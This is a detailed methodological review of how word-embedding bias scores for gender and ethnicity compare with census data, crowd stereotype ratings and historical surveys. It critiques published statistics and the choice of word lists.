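Baker Gillis (2021), in *Sexism in the Judiciary*, measured how strongly words about employment leaned towards men in 6.7 million American court decisions, in five-year steps over a century, and compared the result with women's participation in the workforce. The r² was 0.878, more than twice the best result for any decade in the books Garg and colleagues studied. But the higher figure comes from comparing two long trends, not from a closer match between particular jobs and their workers.

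Bommasani and Liang used employment trends more formally, as one of several tests of whether a bias formula can be trusted. They reason that if people's biases affect what they write, the same biases should affect whom they hire, so a good formula should predict employment. This treats the share of women in a job as a measure of bias in hiring, although training and personal choice affect it too. For each formula, they correlated the average score of 104 occupations with labour statistics over ten decades, and the scores of individual occupations with the 2010 census. The table gives rank correlations, which compare only the order of the values.

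| Formula | Ten decades | 104 occupations, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and Liang | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Garg and colleagues, with cosines | 0.758 | 0.633 |
| Caliskan and colleagues | 0.709 | 0.505 |
| Garg and colleagues, with distances | 0.127 | 0.553 |
| Manzini and colleagues | −0.648 | 0.193 |

The formula of Manzini and colleagues, in the last row, adds the two similarities instead of subtracting them. It still has a correlation of −0.648 with the employment trend, presumably because its average happened to drift in the opposite direction. If its average had drifted in the same direction as employment, the formula would have passed the test despite containing no information about the difference between women and men.

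The distance score used by Garg and colleagues does almost as badly as a random number over the ten decades, with a correlation of 0.127. This is surprising because, in their appendix, the distance and cosine versions correlate at 0.997 across occupations in the 1990 vectors.

Some algebra shows how both results can be true. For an occupation vector w of length 1 and a group average v:

distance² = 1 + (length of v)² − 2 × (w · v)

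The last term, w · v, is the similarity that the cosine version uses. The distance also depends on the length of v, which is the same for every occupation. An average of twenty vectors is shorter when the vectors point in more varied directions, and Garg and colleagues don't describe rescaling it to length 1.

Suppose an occupation has a similarity of 0.3 to both averages, but the men's average has length 0.6 and the women's 0.7. The distances are about 0.87 and 0.94, so the score is about −0.07 even though the occupation is equally similar to both groups. The difference in length shifts every other occupation's score in the same direction. The order of the occupations barely changes, which is why the two versions agree well within a decade. But if the lengths change from one decade to the next, the average score changes for reasons unrelated to occupations. Bommasani and Liang did not investigate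 the cause of the low correlation, but this may be part of it.

The published lines also suggest that changes in the share of women in each occupation, as recorded in the census, explain only part of the rise in the average score. Between 1950 and 1990 the predicted score of an evenly split occupation rose by 0.020. On the common line, the share of women would have to increase by 40 percentage points to raise the score that much, but here the share is fixed at half.

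Jones and colleagues found that the average gender lean of words about careers, family, science and the arts fell from 0.054 to 0.019 between 1800 and 2000. The fall may reflect weakening stereotypes, which researchers hope to detect, but they warn that they can't separate a change in stereotypes from a change in who did the work. More women became scientists over the period, so even books by neutral observers would have linked women more closely with science by the end.

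Jones and colleagues also measured separately how close career words were to the words for women and to the words for men. Career words moved closer to the words for women but did not move away from the words for men. A single score that subtracts one closeness from the other would also rise if career words had moved away from men and stayed where they were relative to women.

A researcher could better test a trend by checking whether the occupations that gained the most women also had the largest rises in score, which would remove any drift common to all of them. Another option is to track words unrelated to gender or work, such as "river" and "table". Friedman and colleagues used random sets of words as this kind of control when they compared countries.

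The closest equivalent in Garg and colleagues is a short list of adjectives for physical appearance, whose average lean did not change detectably after the 1960s. This is only weak evidence against a drift that affected every word, because a small trend is easy to miss in a short list.

### Word frequency

A word's score can also depend on how common the word is. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) measured the gender lean of whole vocabularies in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, using the eight female and eight male words from Caliskan and colleagues. In ready-made GloVe vectors, about the three thousand most common words leaned strongly towards men, and rarer words leaned towards women. In word2vec vectors from Google News, the lean towards men was concentrated in the hundred most common words.

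Common words might really appear in more masculine contexts, so Valentini and colleagues put all the words of English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion, in random order. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but removed its associations with other words. They did this five times and trained new vectors on each version.

Common words still leaned towards men with both GloVe and word2vec. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the scores reflect the difference in frequency between the group words themselves. In Wikipedia, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. A score based directly on how often words occur together did not clearly depend on frequency, although it leaned slightly towards men at all frequencies.

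They tested cosine scores rather than the distance score that Garg and colleagues used. But *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) notes that the various published scores, including this one, tend to give similar results, so the distance score probably has the same weakness.

Of the three findings from the census comparison, the lean towards men in evenly split occupations is the most doubtful, since shuffled text can also produce such a lean. The correlation across occupations is less doubtful. Word frequency could create it only if the names of men's jobs were systematically more common than those of women's jobs, and if the resulting pattern matched the census shares fairly closely.

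The artefact may explain part of the trend over time. If "she" became more common relative to "he" in American books, the artefact would shrink and the average score would rise, even if writers described each occupation as before. Valentini and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Twenge, Campbell and Gentile, which found that pronouns in American books reflected women's status between 1900 and 2008. A rise in the average score might therefore reflect more writing about women in general, which is a real social change, rather than a change in how people thought about particular jobs.

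Garg and colleagues checked for effects of word frequency five years before the shuffling experiment. The words they studied became more common over the century as the collections grew, but the spread of the vectors within each group stayed about the same, so they conclude that the quality of the vectors can't explain the trends. In a separate analysis of 230 adjectives, they included each word's count alongside its stereotype rating, and the count never had a significant effect on the gender score.

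The adjective result is reassuring about the book vectors, but it used plain frequency counts, and Valentini and colleagues found a pattern that follows the logarithm of frequency. Neither check addresses the gap between "he" and "she".

### The choice of group words

In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 professions in the same Google News vectors that Garg and colleagues used. They repeated this with ten pairs of group words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man". With a simple cosine score, only about a quarter of the professions leaned toward the same gender for all ten pairs. Changing the pair shifted a profession's score substantially 69% of the time.

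The results also depended on whether the occupation word was singular or plural. With "she" and "he", "surgeon" leaned towards men and "surgeons" towards women, though people probably don't picture surgeons differently when the word is plural.

Garg and colleagues average twenty words for each gender, which should be far more stable than using a single pair. They say that they did not tune their word lists or vectors to improve the results, and that other lists gave similar results. The checks they describe varied the occupations and adjectives, but not the words representing each group.

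Baker Gillis objects to the choice of group words. She argues that because so many are family words, they probably lie further from words about employment for reasons unrelated to gender. The subtraction should remove much of this effect, since both lists contain ten family words. Some of it would remain if writers mention mothers at home more often than fathers at home, but that difference is itself about gender.

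She also found that small changes to a word list can reverse a result. When she combined the employment words of Caliskan and colleagues with the group words of Garg and colleagues, the employment words leaned slightly towards men in her court decisions. When she used only some of the employment words, they leaned towards women. Both leans were too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between words.

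Other studies of word lists reached similar conclusions. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) compared lists of female words from different papers by their similarity to "unpleasantness" and found highly inconsistent results. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) found that the short lists common in this research usually leave too much uncertainty to claim a systematic bias. Gender was a partial exception, as it was the only category with noticeable differences for individual words. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, examined consistency across training runs, formulas and word choices, and urged researchers to be more critical of bias scores.

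Bommasani and Liang found their formula quite stable. When they cut the group lists to three words each, the new scores in word2vec vectors had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals. This need not contradict Zhang and colleagues, who mainly counted how often a profession changed direction. If a different word list moves every profession a little towards women, many of those near zero will change direction while the order stays almost the same. The correlation with the census depends only on how the scores differ from one another, so a new word list can reverse the apparent gender of "surgeon" and barely change the correlation.

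## Where human judgement explains more than the census

In the Google News vectors, the census accounts for about half of the variation in the gender scores of occupations. The other half might be noise or might contain the stereotypes that researchers want to measure. To find out, Garg and colleagues added a third measure, people's judgements of which jobs are stereotypically women's or men's.

### The crowd ratings

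The ratings came from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), a study best known for its method of removing gender bias from word embeddings. Ten workers in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks, judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The study combined their answers into a rating for each occupation.

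Bolukbasi and colleagues asked about stereotypes because they expected people to agree more about their culture's stereotypes than about their own biases, and to feel more comfortable discussing the stereotypes. Someone who thinks men make excellent nurses can still report that nursing is stereotypically women's work. Workers also didn't need to know how many nurses are women to answer the question.

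The ratings correlated moderately (rank correlation 0.51) with the occupations' positions on a line between "he" and "she" in the Google News vectors. The list of occupations included words such as "maestro", "socialite" and "warrior".

### Three measures of 44 occupations

Garg and colleagues had both ratings and census figures for 44 occupations, including "teacher", "mechanic", "surgeon" and "librarian". They predicted the embedding scores from the census alone, from the ratings alone, and from both together.

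| Predictor of the embedding score | r² |
|---|---|
| Census difference (percentage of women − percentage of men) | 0.452 |
| Crowd stereotype rating | 0.655 |
| Both | 0.669 |

The two predictors overlap, because raters mostly judged the jobs that women do to be stereotypically female (the correlation between ratings and census is about 0.73). Subtraction shows how much each one adds to the other:

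- The census adds 0.669 − 0.655 = 0.014 to the ratings.
- The ratings add 0.669 − 0.452 = 0.217 to the census.

Adding census data to the human ratings barely improves the prediction of embedding bias, whereas adding the ratings to the census data improves it a lot. In the joint regression, the ratings remain highly significant, but the census term is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.203), which means that a useless predictor would do at least this well about one time in five. Garg and colleagues conclude that the embedding follows human stereotypes more closely than it follows the actual workforce.

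Head counts may still have some influence of their own, despite the p-value. After allowing for the ratings, the correlation between census and embedding is about 0.20, and the small number of jobs leaves a wide 95% interval, from roughly −0.11 to 0.47. The ratings correlate more strongly with the embedding than the census does (0.81 against 0.67), but the evidence for this difference is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.05 on a standard test for comparing two such correlations.

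### The residual test

Garg and colleagues then asked whether the embedding and the raters deviate from the census on the same jobs. They fitted one line to predict each job's embedding score from its census difference, and another to predict its crowd rating from the same difference. This gives each job two residuals. The first is positive if the embedding associates the job with women more strongly than the census difference predicts, and the second is positive if the raters do. If the embedding and the ratings were related only through the head counts, the two sets of residuals would be unrelated.

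The article reports a correlation of 0.811 between them. The regression table in the appendix implies a lower figure, because this correlation follows directly from the t-value of the ratings in the joint regression (5.179) and the degrees of freedom (44 jobs minus 3 fitted numbers, or 41):

r = t ÷ √(t² + degrees of freedom) = 5.179 ÷ √(26.82 + 41) = 0.63

The r² values give the same answer. The census leaves 1 − 0.452 = 0.548 of the variation unexplained. The ratings account for 0.217 of that, or about 40%, and the square root of 0.40 is 0.63. This second calculation is a useful check because the appendix contains copying errors. Three of its tables print the same constant to four decimal places for different regressions. In their 2017 preprint, Garg and colleagues ran the same test with the logarithm of the shares and got 0.65, which also supports the lower figure.

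The published 0.811 is very close to 0.809, the plain correlation between ratings and embedding scores. It may be a correlation from before the census part was removed, but this is a guess.

The conclusion holds with either number. A correlation of 0.63 across 44 jobs would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.78. But the result is weaker than it would be with 0.811, because the ratings account for about 40% of the variation the census leaves unexplained, rather than 66%.

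Garg and colleagues say this analysis shows that language is "even more biased than could be accounted for by occupation data". The test supports the claim that text contains gender associations that the head counts don't explain, but it can't show that text exaggerates the head counts, because the residuals from a fitted line always average zero. If some jobs lie closer to women than the line predicts, others must lie closer to men.

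### The largest residuals

The appendix lists the ten largest residuals in each direction, without their sizes. All twenty jobs are among the 44 that the crowd rated.

| Closer to women than the census predicts | Closer to men than the census predicts |
|---|---|
| nurse, housekeeper, gardener, clerk, librarian, sailor, judge, artist, dancer, painter | secretary, mechanic, musician, architect, janitor, carpenter, broker, geologist, accountant, economist |

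Women do most of the work in nursing and housekeeping, so the line predicts that "nurse" and "housekeeper" will lean towards women. Both words lean further than predicted, as one would expect from a stereotype. "Mechanic" and "carpenter", jobs done mostly by men, likewise lean further towards men than the line predicts.

"Sailor" is harder to explain as a stereotype, since few people picture a sailor as a woman. But a positive residual doesn't mean that a word is closer to women than to men. The line for the 44 jobs is roughly:

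score = 0.0007 × difference − 0.014

For a job in which 2% of the workers are women, the difference is −96 and the predicted score is about −0.081. If the word's actual score were −0.03, it would still lean towards men, but its residual would be about 0.05 towards women. "Sailor" may be less masculine in the news than you would expect from an almost entirely male workforce.

The most surprising word is "secretary", which has the largest residual towards men if the list is in order of size. Most office secretaries are women, which is also the stereotype. Government titles are the likely reason, as in Sutton and colleagues' British data. This is an inference, because Garg and colleagues don't discuss the word. But "secretary" and "official" are also both among the ten occupations closest to Asian surnames in the same vectors, which would make sense if the articles were about party secretaries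 and government officials.

If this explanation is right, the residual for "secretary" arises because the word has two meanings, and it has little to do with how people see office work. Garg and colleagues warn against dwelling on the rankings of individual words, because embeddings are noisy.

### The circularity objection

A sceptic could object that the comparison isn't really a test, because no result could count against the method. Researchers take agreement with the census as evidence that the method works, and disagreement as evidence of a stereotype. For example, they would treat the embedding as validated if "nurse" matched the official share of women in nursing, but would report a stereotype if the word leaned further towards women.

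The objection is a good one against any study that uses only an embedding and a census, because those two sources cannot separate a stereotype from a second meaning of the word, a badly matched job category or noise.

Garg and colleagues could test whether the census residuals for their 44 jobs reflected stereotypes or noise, because they had human ratings of those jobs. Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected the ratings for another purpose, and the raters judged the occupations without reference to the residuals, although the two studies share an author, James Zou. If the residuals had been noise, their correlation with the ratings would probably have fallen between −0.30 and 0.30, which would have counted against the stereotype explanation. The actual correlation was well outside that range.

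This answer doesn't extend to residuals that nobody has checked. Garg and colleagues suggest using embeddings as a measurement tool where crowd ratings can't be collected, such as for the past. But this means there are no crowd ratings to check a residual from 1910 against, and the book vectors for that decade fit the census much less well than the Google News vectors do. A residual from 1910 is therefore still open to the objection.

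With only 44 jobs, a handful of unusual words can shift the correlation. Garg and colleagues also caution that workers on Mechanical Turk may not represent the American population. A more serious problem is that the ratings may have explained more than the census partly because the census figures were a poor match for the words. This problem depends on how much ordinary people know about who does which job.

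### How well people estimate the real shares

People know a good deal about the share of women in different roles. *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms* (Garnham, Doehren and Gygax, 2015) uses estimates from an earlier survey in which 281 people judged the percentage of women in 422 roles, mostly occupations. The survey asked respondents to estimate the real proportions, regardless of their views on gender equality. Garnham and colleagues then searched for the actual figures, mainly in employment data from Britain's Office for National Statistics, and found them for 290 roles.

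| Roles | Number | Correlation between estimated and actual share |
|---|---|---|
| All with a figure | 290 | 0.755 |
| Good match between role and figure | 205 | 0.849 |
| Questionable match | 85 | 0.273 |

On average, people estimated that 43% of workers in a role were women, and the real average was 44%. Their estimates were off by more than 50 percentage points for only seven roles, including "tailor", "barber" and "butler", and in each case they overestimated the share of men. The official figure was questionable for six of the seven. For example, the statistics omit groups too small to estimate reliably, so shoemakers appear to be 0% women when the true figure could be as high as 43%.

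Respondents were better at ordering jobs by their share of women than at judging the size of the differences. A follow-up paper, *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* (Gygax, Garnham and Doehren, 2016), reports that among the 205 well-matched roles, estimates rose by only 0.48 points for each point of real difference. On the fitted line, people would put a job with 10% women at about 29%, and a job with 90% women at about 67%. A reluctance to choose the ends of the scale may explain some of this narrowing, but Gygax and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it.

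They also warn that a high correlation doesn't show that people learn the shares by observing the world. A common belief that girls are worse at mathematics could discourage girls from becoming mathematicians and separately lead people to guess that most mathematicians are men. The guess would be accurate, but the belief behind it would still be a prejudice that helped make it accurate.

Even accurate knowledge of the numbers doesn't determine what people picture. Gygax and colleagues describe a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon cries out, "that is my son!" Many people in a 2006 experiment couldn't explain this because it didn't occur to them that the surgeon could be the boy's mother, though most of them would presumably have agreed that some surgeons are women.

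More recent work also finds that stereotypes about a role are hard to separate from beliefs about who fills it. In *Stimulus Selection Based on Gender Ratios*, Kim, Gabriel and colleagues chose roles by their gender ratios and asked people to name and rate the roles' attributes. They conclude that the ratios capture both stereotypes and beliefs about who fills a role.

### Were the ratings just a better head count?

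The correlation for the 85 questionable roles is low (0.273), probably because respondents were estimating the share of women in one group while the official statistics covered another. For example, the official figure for "author" included some software developers, and "manager" appeared in 1,336 job descriptions spread over 121 official categories.

Garg and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they merged census categories by hand to fit single words. Suppose that a job's real share of women, among the people whom the word usually describes, has a correlation of 0.9 with the embedding score and 0.9 with the crowd rating. Suppose also that the census figure is a poor match for the word and has a correlation of only 0.8 with that real share. If all the errors are independent, then:

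- ratings and embedding correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- census and embedding correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- ratings and census also correlate at 0.72
- the residuals correlate at (0.81 − 0.72²) ÷ (1 − 0.72²) = 0.61

These invented numbers are close to the real ones, but the example contains no stereotypes, only head counts and errors. The ratings explain more than the census figure because they measure the head count better.

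The crowd ratings would need a correlation of about 0.94 with the real shares to reproduce the observed correlations exactly. That is higher than the 0.849 Garnham and colleagues found for their well-matched roles, even though their respondents were trying to estimate numbers and the Mechanical Turk workers were not. So errors in the census figures probably don't explain the whole advantage of the ratings, but they may well have inflated it. Repeating the analysis with only the jobs whose official category closely matches the word would help settle the question.

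*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in newer systems, using more jobs and a different set of ratings. The researchers had ten language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write the openings of stories about people in 106 occupations. Each model wrote 75 openings per occupation, and the researchers inferred the main character's gender from the name. For all ten models, the ranking of occupations by gender was closer to human ratings from 2003 than to American labour statistics. The difference was sometimes small. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation was 0.57 with the human ratings and 0.54 with the labour statistics.

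This makes it less likely that the result from the 44 jobs was a fluke. The matching problem remains, though, because "writer" and "author" had separate human ratings but shared one official figure. Such a mismatch again puts the official statistics at a disadvantage.

### Adjectives rated in 1977 and 1990

Most research on stereotypes in embeddings covers more than jobs, so it also matters whether embeddings agree with people's judgements on other subjects. For *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) surveyed 247 Mechanical Turk workers about 57 kinds of people, such as judges, toddlers and bullies. They compared the answers with embeddings along seventeen dimensions, including gender, age, race and how good or powerful each kind of person seems.

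The embeddings matched beliefs about gender much better than beliefs about race. Gender was a fairly easy test because twelve of the 57 words, such as "mother" and "boy", are female or male by definition. But Joseph and Morgan checked that their main results also held for other data, including Bolukbasi and colleagues' ratings of 287 occupations. They also found that embeddings were significantly more accurate for beliefs that were extreme and widely shared, so an embedding that places "nurse" and "mechanic" correctly may be much less reliable for jobs people have no strong opinion about.

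For historical data on personality traits, Garg and colleagues used two surveys by the psychologists Williams and Best, published in 1977 and 1990, in which people scored adjectives such as "headstrong", "fickle" and "talkative" for their association with women or men. Of the 300 adjectives, 230 were common enough in the books to use. Garg and colleagues compared the 1977 scores with the vectors for the 1970s, and the 1990 scores with those for the 1990s.

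The relationship was statistically significant both times, but weak. The article gives an r² of at least 0.095, while the regression tables in the appendix give 0.062 for the 1970s and 0.095 for the 1990s, even with word frequency as an additional predictor. The survey therefore explains less than a tenth of the variation in the adjectives' scores. Garg and colleagues write that the embedding captures these stereotypes, "although noisily".

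These figures can't be fairly compared with the 0.655 for the crowd ratings of occupations, because that figure came from the much larger Google News collection. In the same book vectors, the census accounted for 18% of the variation in occupation scores in the 1970s and 12% in the 1990s. The figures for adjectives were clearly lower in the 1970s but only slightly lower in the 1990s, so the book vectors probably explain much of the weakness.

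The adjectives themselves may explain some of the rest. Many of them, such as "cold", "natural" and "original", describe things at least as often as people, so their vectors mix the two uses. Others, such as "practical" and "honest", probably have no strong gender stereotype, and Joseph and Morgan's results suggest that scores for such words would be the least accurate.

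## Surnames and the ethnic make-up of occupations

The American census records workers' race and Hispanic origin as well as their sex, so Garg and colleagues could repeat their check for ethnic groups. English has no pronouns for Asian or Hispanic people, so they used surnames to represent these groups. The agreement with the census was much weaker than for gender, and for Asian Americans it was barely detectable.

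### Twenty surnames for each group

Many surnames belong mostly to one racial or ethnic group. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017), more than 98% of Americans named Xiong are Asian, more than 96% of those named Barajas are Hispanic, and almost 98% of those named Yoder are White. If newspapers use the names Chen and Wong in the same contexts as the word "engineer", the vector for "engineer" should end up close to the vectors for those names.

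Garg and colleagues started from a table of American surnames and their ethnic make-up, which the news site FiveThirtyEight published in 2014. For each group, they took the 50 names with the highest percentage of bearers from that group, out of the country's 5,000 most common surnames, and the 50 names with the most bearers from that group. They then kept the 20 names that appeared most often in their historical book collection.

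The final lists include "Anderson" and "Nelson" for White Americans, "Garcia" and "Lopez" for Hispanic Americans, and "Wang", "Kim" and "Singh" for Asian Americans. Preferring frequent names makes sense because frequent words get more reliable vectors, but it favours names that are common in print, which may not be typical of the group. "Nguyen", a very common Vietnamese surname, is missing, probably because it seldom appeared in American books in the early twentieth century.

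Some of the chosen names have other uses. "Hong" often comes before "Kong", "Cruz" often follows "Santa", and "Castro" in a news report may well refer to the Cuban leader. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, warn that inferring researchers' race from their names can itself create bias. Averaging twenty names reduces the influence of any single one, but it doesn't help if many of them are unusual in the same way.

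The surname lists also reflect modern information, even when they are used with historical vectors trained on old books. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census* dates its modern series of surname tables from the 1990 census, so there is no equivalent table for 1910. In a book from that decade, "Kim" could easily refer to the hero of Kipling's novel rather than to someone with that surname.

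### Why the study leaves out Black Americans

When Garg and colleagues ran the same procedure for Black Americans, they got almost the same list as for White Americans, because a rule that favours common names tends to pick names that are common in both groups. *Last names*, a web page that republishes census figures, lists Smith as the most common surname in the country, with 2,442,977 bearers. Of these, 70.9% are White and 23.1%, or about 565,000 people, are Black.

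Some surnames are distinctively Black. More than 87% of Americans named Washington are Black, and The Journal's *Asian surnames have been the fastest growing in the U.S* also lists Pierre, Jefferson, Mohamed and Booker. But in books and newspapers, "Washington" usually means the capital or the first president, so its vector would contain little information about Black Americans. Caliskan and colleagues avoided this problem by using first names.

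The overlap also affects the groups that stayed in the study. The White list includes "Williams", "Jackson" and "Robinson", which many Black Americans also have, so the average vector for White surnames partly reflects text about Black people. Garg and colleagues compare both Asian and Hispanic surnames with this average.

### A comparison with White workers only

For gender, the census measure was the percentage of women minus the percentage of men. For ethnic groups, Garg and colleagues first set aside everyone who belongs to neither of the two groups:

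difference = (minority % − White %) ÷ (minority % + White %)

The result runs from −1 to 1, and their plots show it multiplied by 100. In an invented job where 20% of the workers are Asian and 60% are White, the difference is (20 − 60) ÷ (20 + 60) = −0.5, or −50 on the plots. Asian workers make up a quarter of the two groups combined. The table compares this job with two other invented ones.

| Asian | White | Everyone else | Calculation | Difference |
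|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20% | −40 ÷ 80 | −50 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | −20 ÷ 40 | −50 |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | −85 ÷ 95 | −89 |

The first two jobs get the same value, although the first has twice the share of Asian workers. This is reasonable, because the embedding score also compares only two groups of surnames. If most workers in the second job are Hispanic, that should affect how close the job is to Hispanic surnames, but not necessarily the balance between Asian and White ones.

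The two measures do not match, though, because the census measure excludes Black workers, while text about a Black carpenter named Williams still moves "carpenter" closer to the White surnames in the embedding.

### The fit across 64 occupations

Garg and colleagues compared the Google News vectors with 2010 census data for 64 occupations. The table shows their results beside the earlier gender result. The last column shows how much using census data reduces the typical error in predicting a job's embedding score, compared with guessing the average score for every job.

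| Comparison | Occupations | r² | r (95% interval) | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, 2015 | 66 | 0.499 | 0.71 (0.56 to 0.81) | 29% |
| Hispanic and White, 2010 | 64 | 0.279 | 0.53 (0.32 to 0.69) | 15% |
| Asian and White, 2010 | 64 | 0.065 | 0.25 (0.01 to 0.47) | 3% |

The Hispanic result is a respectable positive control. If scores and shares were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would occur less than once in 100,000 tries, while one at least as strong as the Asian result would occur about once in 24 (p = 0.041). Garg and colleagues correctly describe both as significant by the usual 5% standard, but the Hispanic result deserves more confidence.

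With an r² of 0.065, the vectors probably contain some information about which jobs Asian Americans hold. The correlation is too weak to support estimates for individual jobs, because knowing the census share improves the prediction by only 3%. A researcher also can't treat a job's distance from the line as a stereotype, because the residuals contain 93.5% of the variation and nobody has checked them against human ratings the way Garg and colleagues did for gender.

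The low figure also weakens the case for using Asian surnames to study adjectives. Durrheim and colleagues conclude that embeddings give valid estimates of social biases, but they cite this study's gender checks and not its ethnic ones. Their evidence on race comes from a different study, which used labels such as "black" and "white" instead of surnames.

### The narrow spread of Asian shares

The correlations are weak partly because the census figures cover a limited range. Asian Americans make up about 7% of the population, according to The Journal, so few occupations can have a large Asian share. In the plots, the Asian differences lie between about −100 and −60, so Asian workers are at most about 20% of the two groups combined. The Hispanic differences lie between about −90 and −20, which corresponds to shares of 5% to 40%. A narrower spread would also have lowered the correlation for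 Caliskan and colleagues' 50 occupations.

The regression tables can be used to estimate how much this matters. In both comparisons, the fitted score rises by about 0.0006 for each point of difference in census share. But the standard deviation of the differences works out at about 20 points for the Hispanic comparison and 12 for the Asian one. If the Asian differences had been as spread out as the Hispanic ones, with the same fitted line and the same scatter around it, r² would have been about 0.16 instead of 0.065.

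That is still well below 0.279. The remaining gap arises because the Asian scores scatter more widely around their line (a typical distance of 0.027, compared with 0.019). The narrow spread therefore explains only part of the weak result.

The height of the Asian line is also odd. The published equation is roughly:

score = 0.0006 × difference + 0.109

For an occupation whose workers are all White, the difference is −100 and the predicted score is about 0.049. A positive score means closer to the Asian surnames, so the line places even this occupation on the Asian side. Garg and colleagues say that the constants are hard to interpret because the groups differ so much in size, and leave them out of the main discussion. One possible cause of the positive score is a difference in length between the two average vectors, which may also have affected the gender scores. A researcher can use this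 scale to compare occupations but can't draw conclusions from whether a score is above or below zero.

### Growing populations

Garg and colleagues repeated their plot of average scores and average census differences for the historical book vectors, this time using Asian surnames. Both averages rose over the century, and the researchers describe the increase as "well tracked". They report how well individual occupations matched the census in each decade for gender, but not for Asian surnames.

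The average difference between the Asian and White shares of workers in each job mostly reflects the size of the Asian population. Suppose that 2% of the workers in every job are Asian and the rest are White. If the Asian population doubles and the newcomers spread across the same jobs, the Asian share becomes 4% everywhere and the average difference rises from −96 to −92 percentage points, even though Asian Americans do the same kinds of work as before. A larger population will probably also appear more often in books, which could raise the embedding score for reasons unrelated to work.

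Garg and colleagues acknowledge that immigration drastically changed the size of each group and that this may interact with stereotypes and occupational shares. Their historical findings about Asian Americans therefore have no job-by-job check. The only such check they report uses Google News and has an r² of 0.065.

### People in Asia and workers in America

Garg and colleagues describe their Asian surnames as "primarily but not exclusively Chinese". Fifteen of the twenty are also on their separate list of Chinese surnames, and the other five are Cho, Kim, Shah, Khan and Singh. The census category also includes Filipino, Vietnamese and Japanese Americans, who may well do different work from Chinese Americans. Many Filipino Americans have Spanish surnames, so a Filipino nurse named Cruz is Asian in the census but has a surname on the Hispanic list.

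The ten occupations closest to the Asian surnames in the Google News embedding are professor, official, secretary, conductor, physicist, scientist, chemist, tailor, accountant and engineer. Garg and colleagues interpret the academic jobs as reflecting the stereotype of Asian Americans as a "model minority", a group supposed to succeed through education and hard work.

Another explanation is that many of the people in these articles don't live in the United States. A report about a physicist in Beijing or an official in Taipei moves "physicist" or "official" closer to Chinese surnames, but neither person appears in the American census. This is an inference, because Garg and colleagues did not separate domestic from foreign news. Foreign coverage would explain why "official" and "secretary" rank so high, and it would lower the correlation with the census even if the vectors reflected the articles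 perfectly. A test could train new vectors only on articles about the United States and check whether r² rises.

Hispanic surnames also appear in news from abroad, but the problem is probably smaller. The ten occupations closest to these surnames include housekeeper, janitor, cashier and driver, which look more like jobs that Hispanic Americans do than subjects of foreign reporting.

The closest occupation on the White list is "smith", because Smith is a common surname and appears in the same contexts as other surnames. Garg and colleagues excluded it from the regressions, along with words with several meanings, such as "conductor". But their full list of occupations also contains "baker", "cook", "carpenter", "mason", "porter" and "weaver", which are also surnames. The ethnic regressions cover only two fewer jobs than the gender regression, so most of these words probably stayed in.

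### Three surveys of Princeton students

Garg and colleagues also checked their surnames against surveys of stereotypes. In studies published in 1933, 1951 and 1969, psychologists asked Princeton undergraduates which traits applied to each of ten ethnic and national groups. A trait's score is the percentage of students who said it applied. Garg and colleagues used only the scores for Chinese people, because Chinese surnames are easy to distinguish and common enough in the books.

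The students' judgements are a better ground truth for the surnames than the census is. The students judged Chinese people in general, so a book about China is relevant to their judgements but not to the make-up of the American workforce.

In the first test, the researchers compared 35 survey scores for traits with how close the trait words were to Chinese surnames in embeddings of books from the matching decade. The traits included "superstitious", "sly", "industrious" and "loyal". The r² was 0.146 (p = 0.023). The 35 scores cover only 15 traits, most of which appear more than once, so they are not independent. If "sly" has an unusual vector for some unrelated reason, it can distort the result in several decades.

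In a second test, Garg and colleagues compared changes in the 12 traits with scores in both 1933 and 1969. They checked whether the traits that more students chose in the later survey had also moved closer to Chinese surnames, and found an r² of 0.472 (p = 0.014). This design is better because it cancels errors that stay constant. For example, "quiet" describes streets and evenings as well as people, but if it did so equally in both periods, the subtraction removes the effect.

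With only 12 traits, however, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.90. The regression table also reports strongly skewed residuals, which suggests that at least one trait lies far from the line. The p-value relies on the assumption that the residuals are roughly normally distributed, which the table's test rejects (p = 0.001). Removing a single trait could change the result considerably in either direction.

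The surveys polled students at one elite university, who can't represent American opinion. The 12 traits were all among those students chose most often in 1933, so the second test can't detect a stereotype that arose later. Garg and colleagues note that the surveys have attracted methodological criticism but call them "our best method to validate" historical stereotypes. That may be true, since few other surveys go back so far. The second test is encouraging evidence that the vectors follow real changes in opinion, but it is weak support for conclusions about Asian Americans that span a century.

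### Rare names and unpleasant words

How often names appear in the text may also distort measures of ethnic bias. Caliskan and colleagues found that African American first names are closer to unpleasant words, and Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, found a similar bias in most of the embeddings he examined. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, showed that such a score may largely measure how rare the names are rather than prejudice in the text.

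Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that embedding programs tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name can therefore end up closer to unpleasant words, whatever people write about those who have it.

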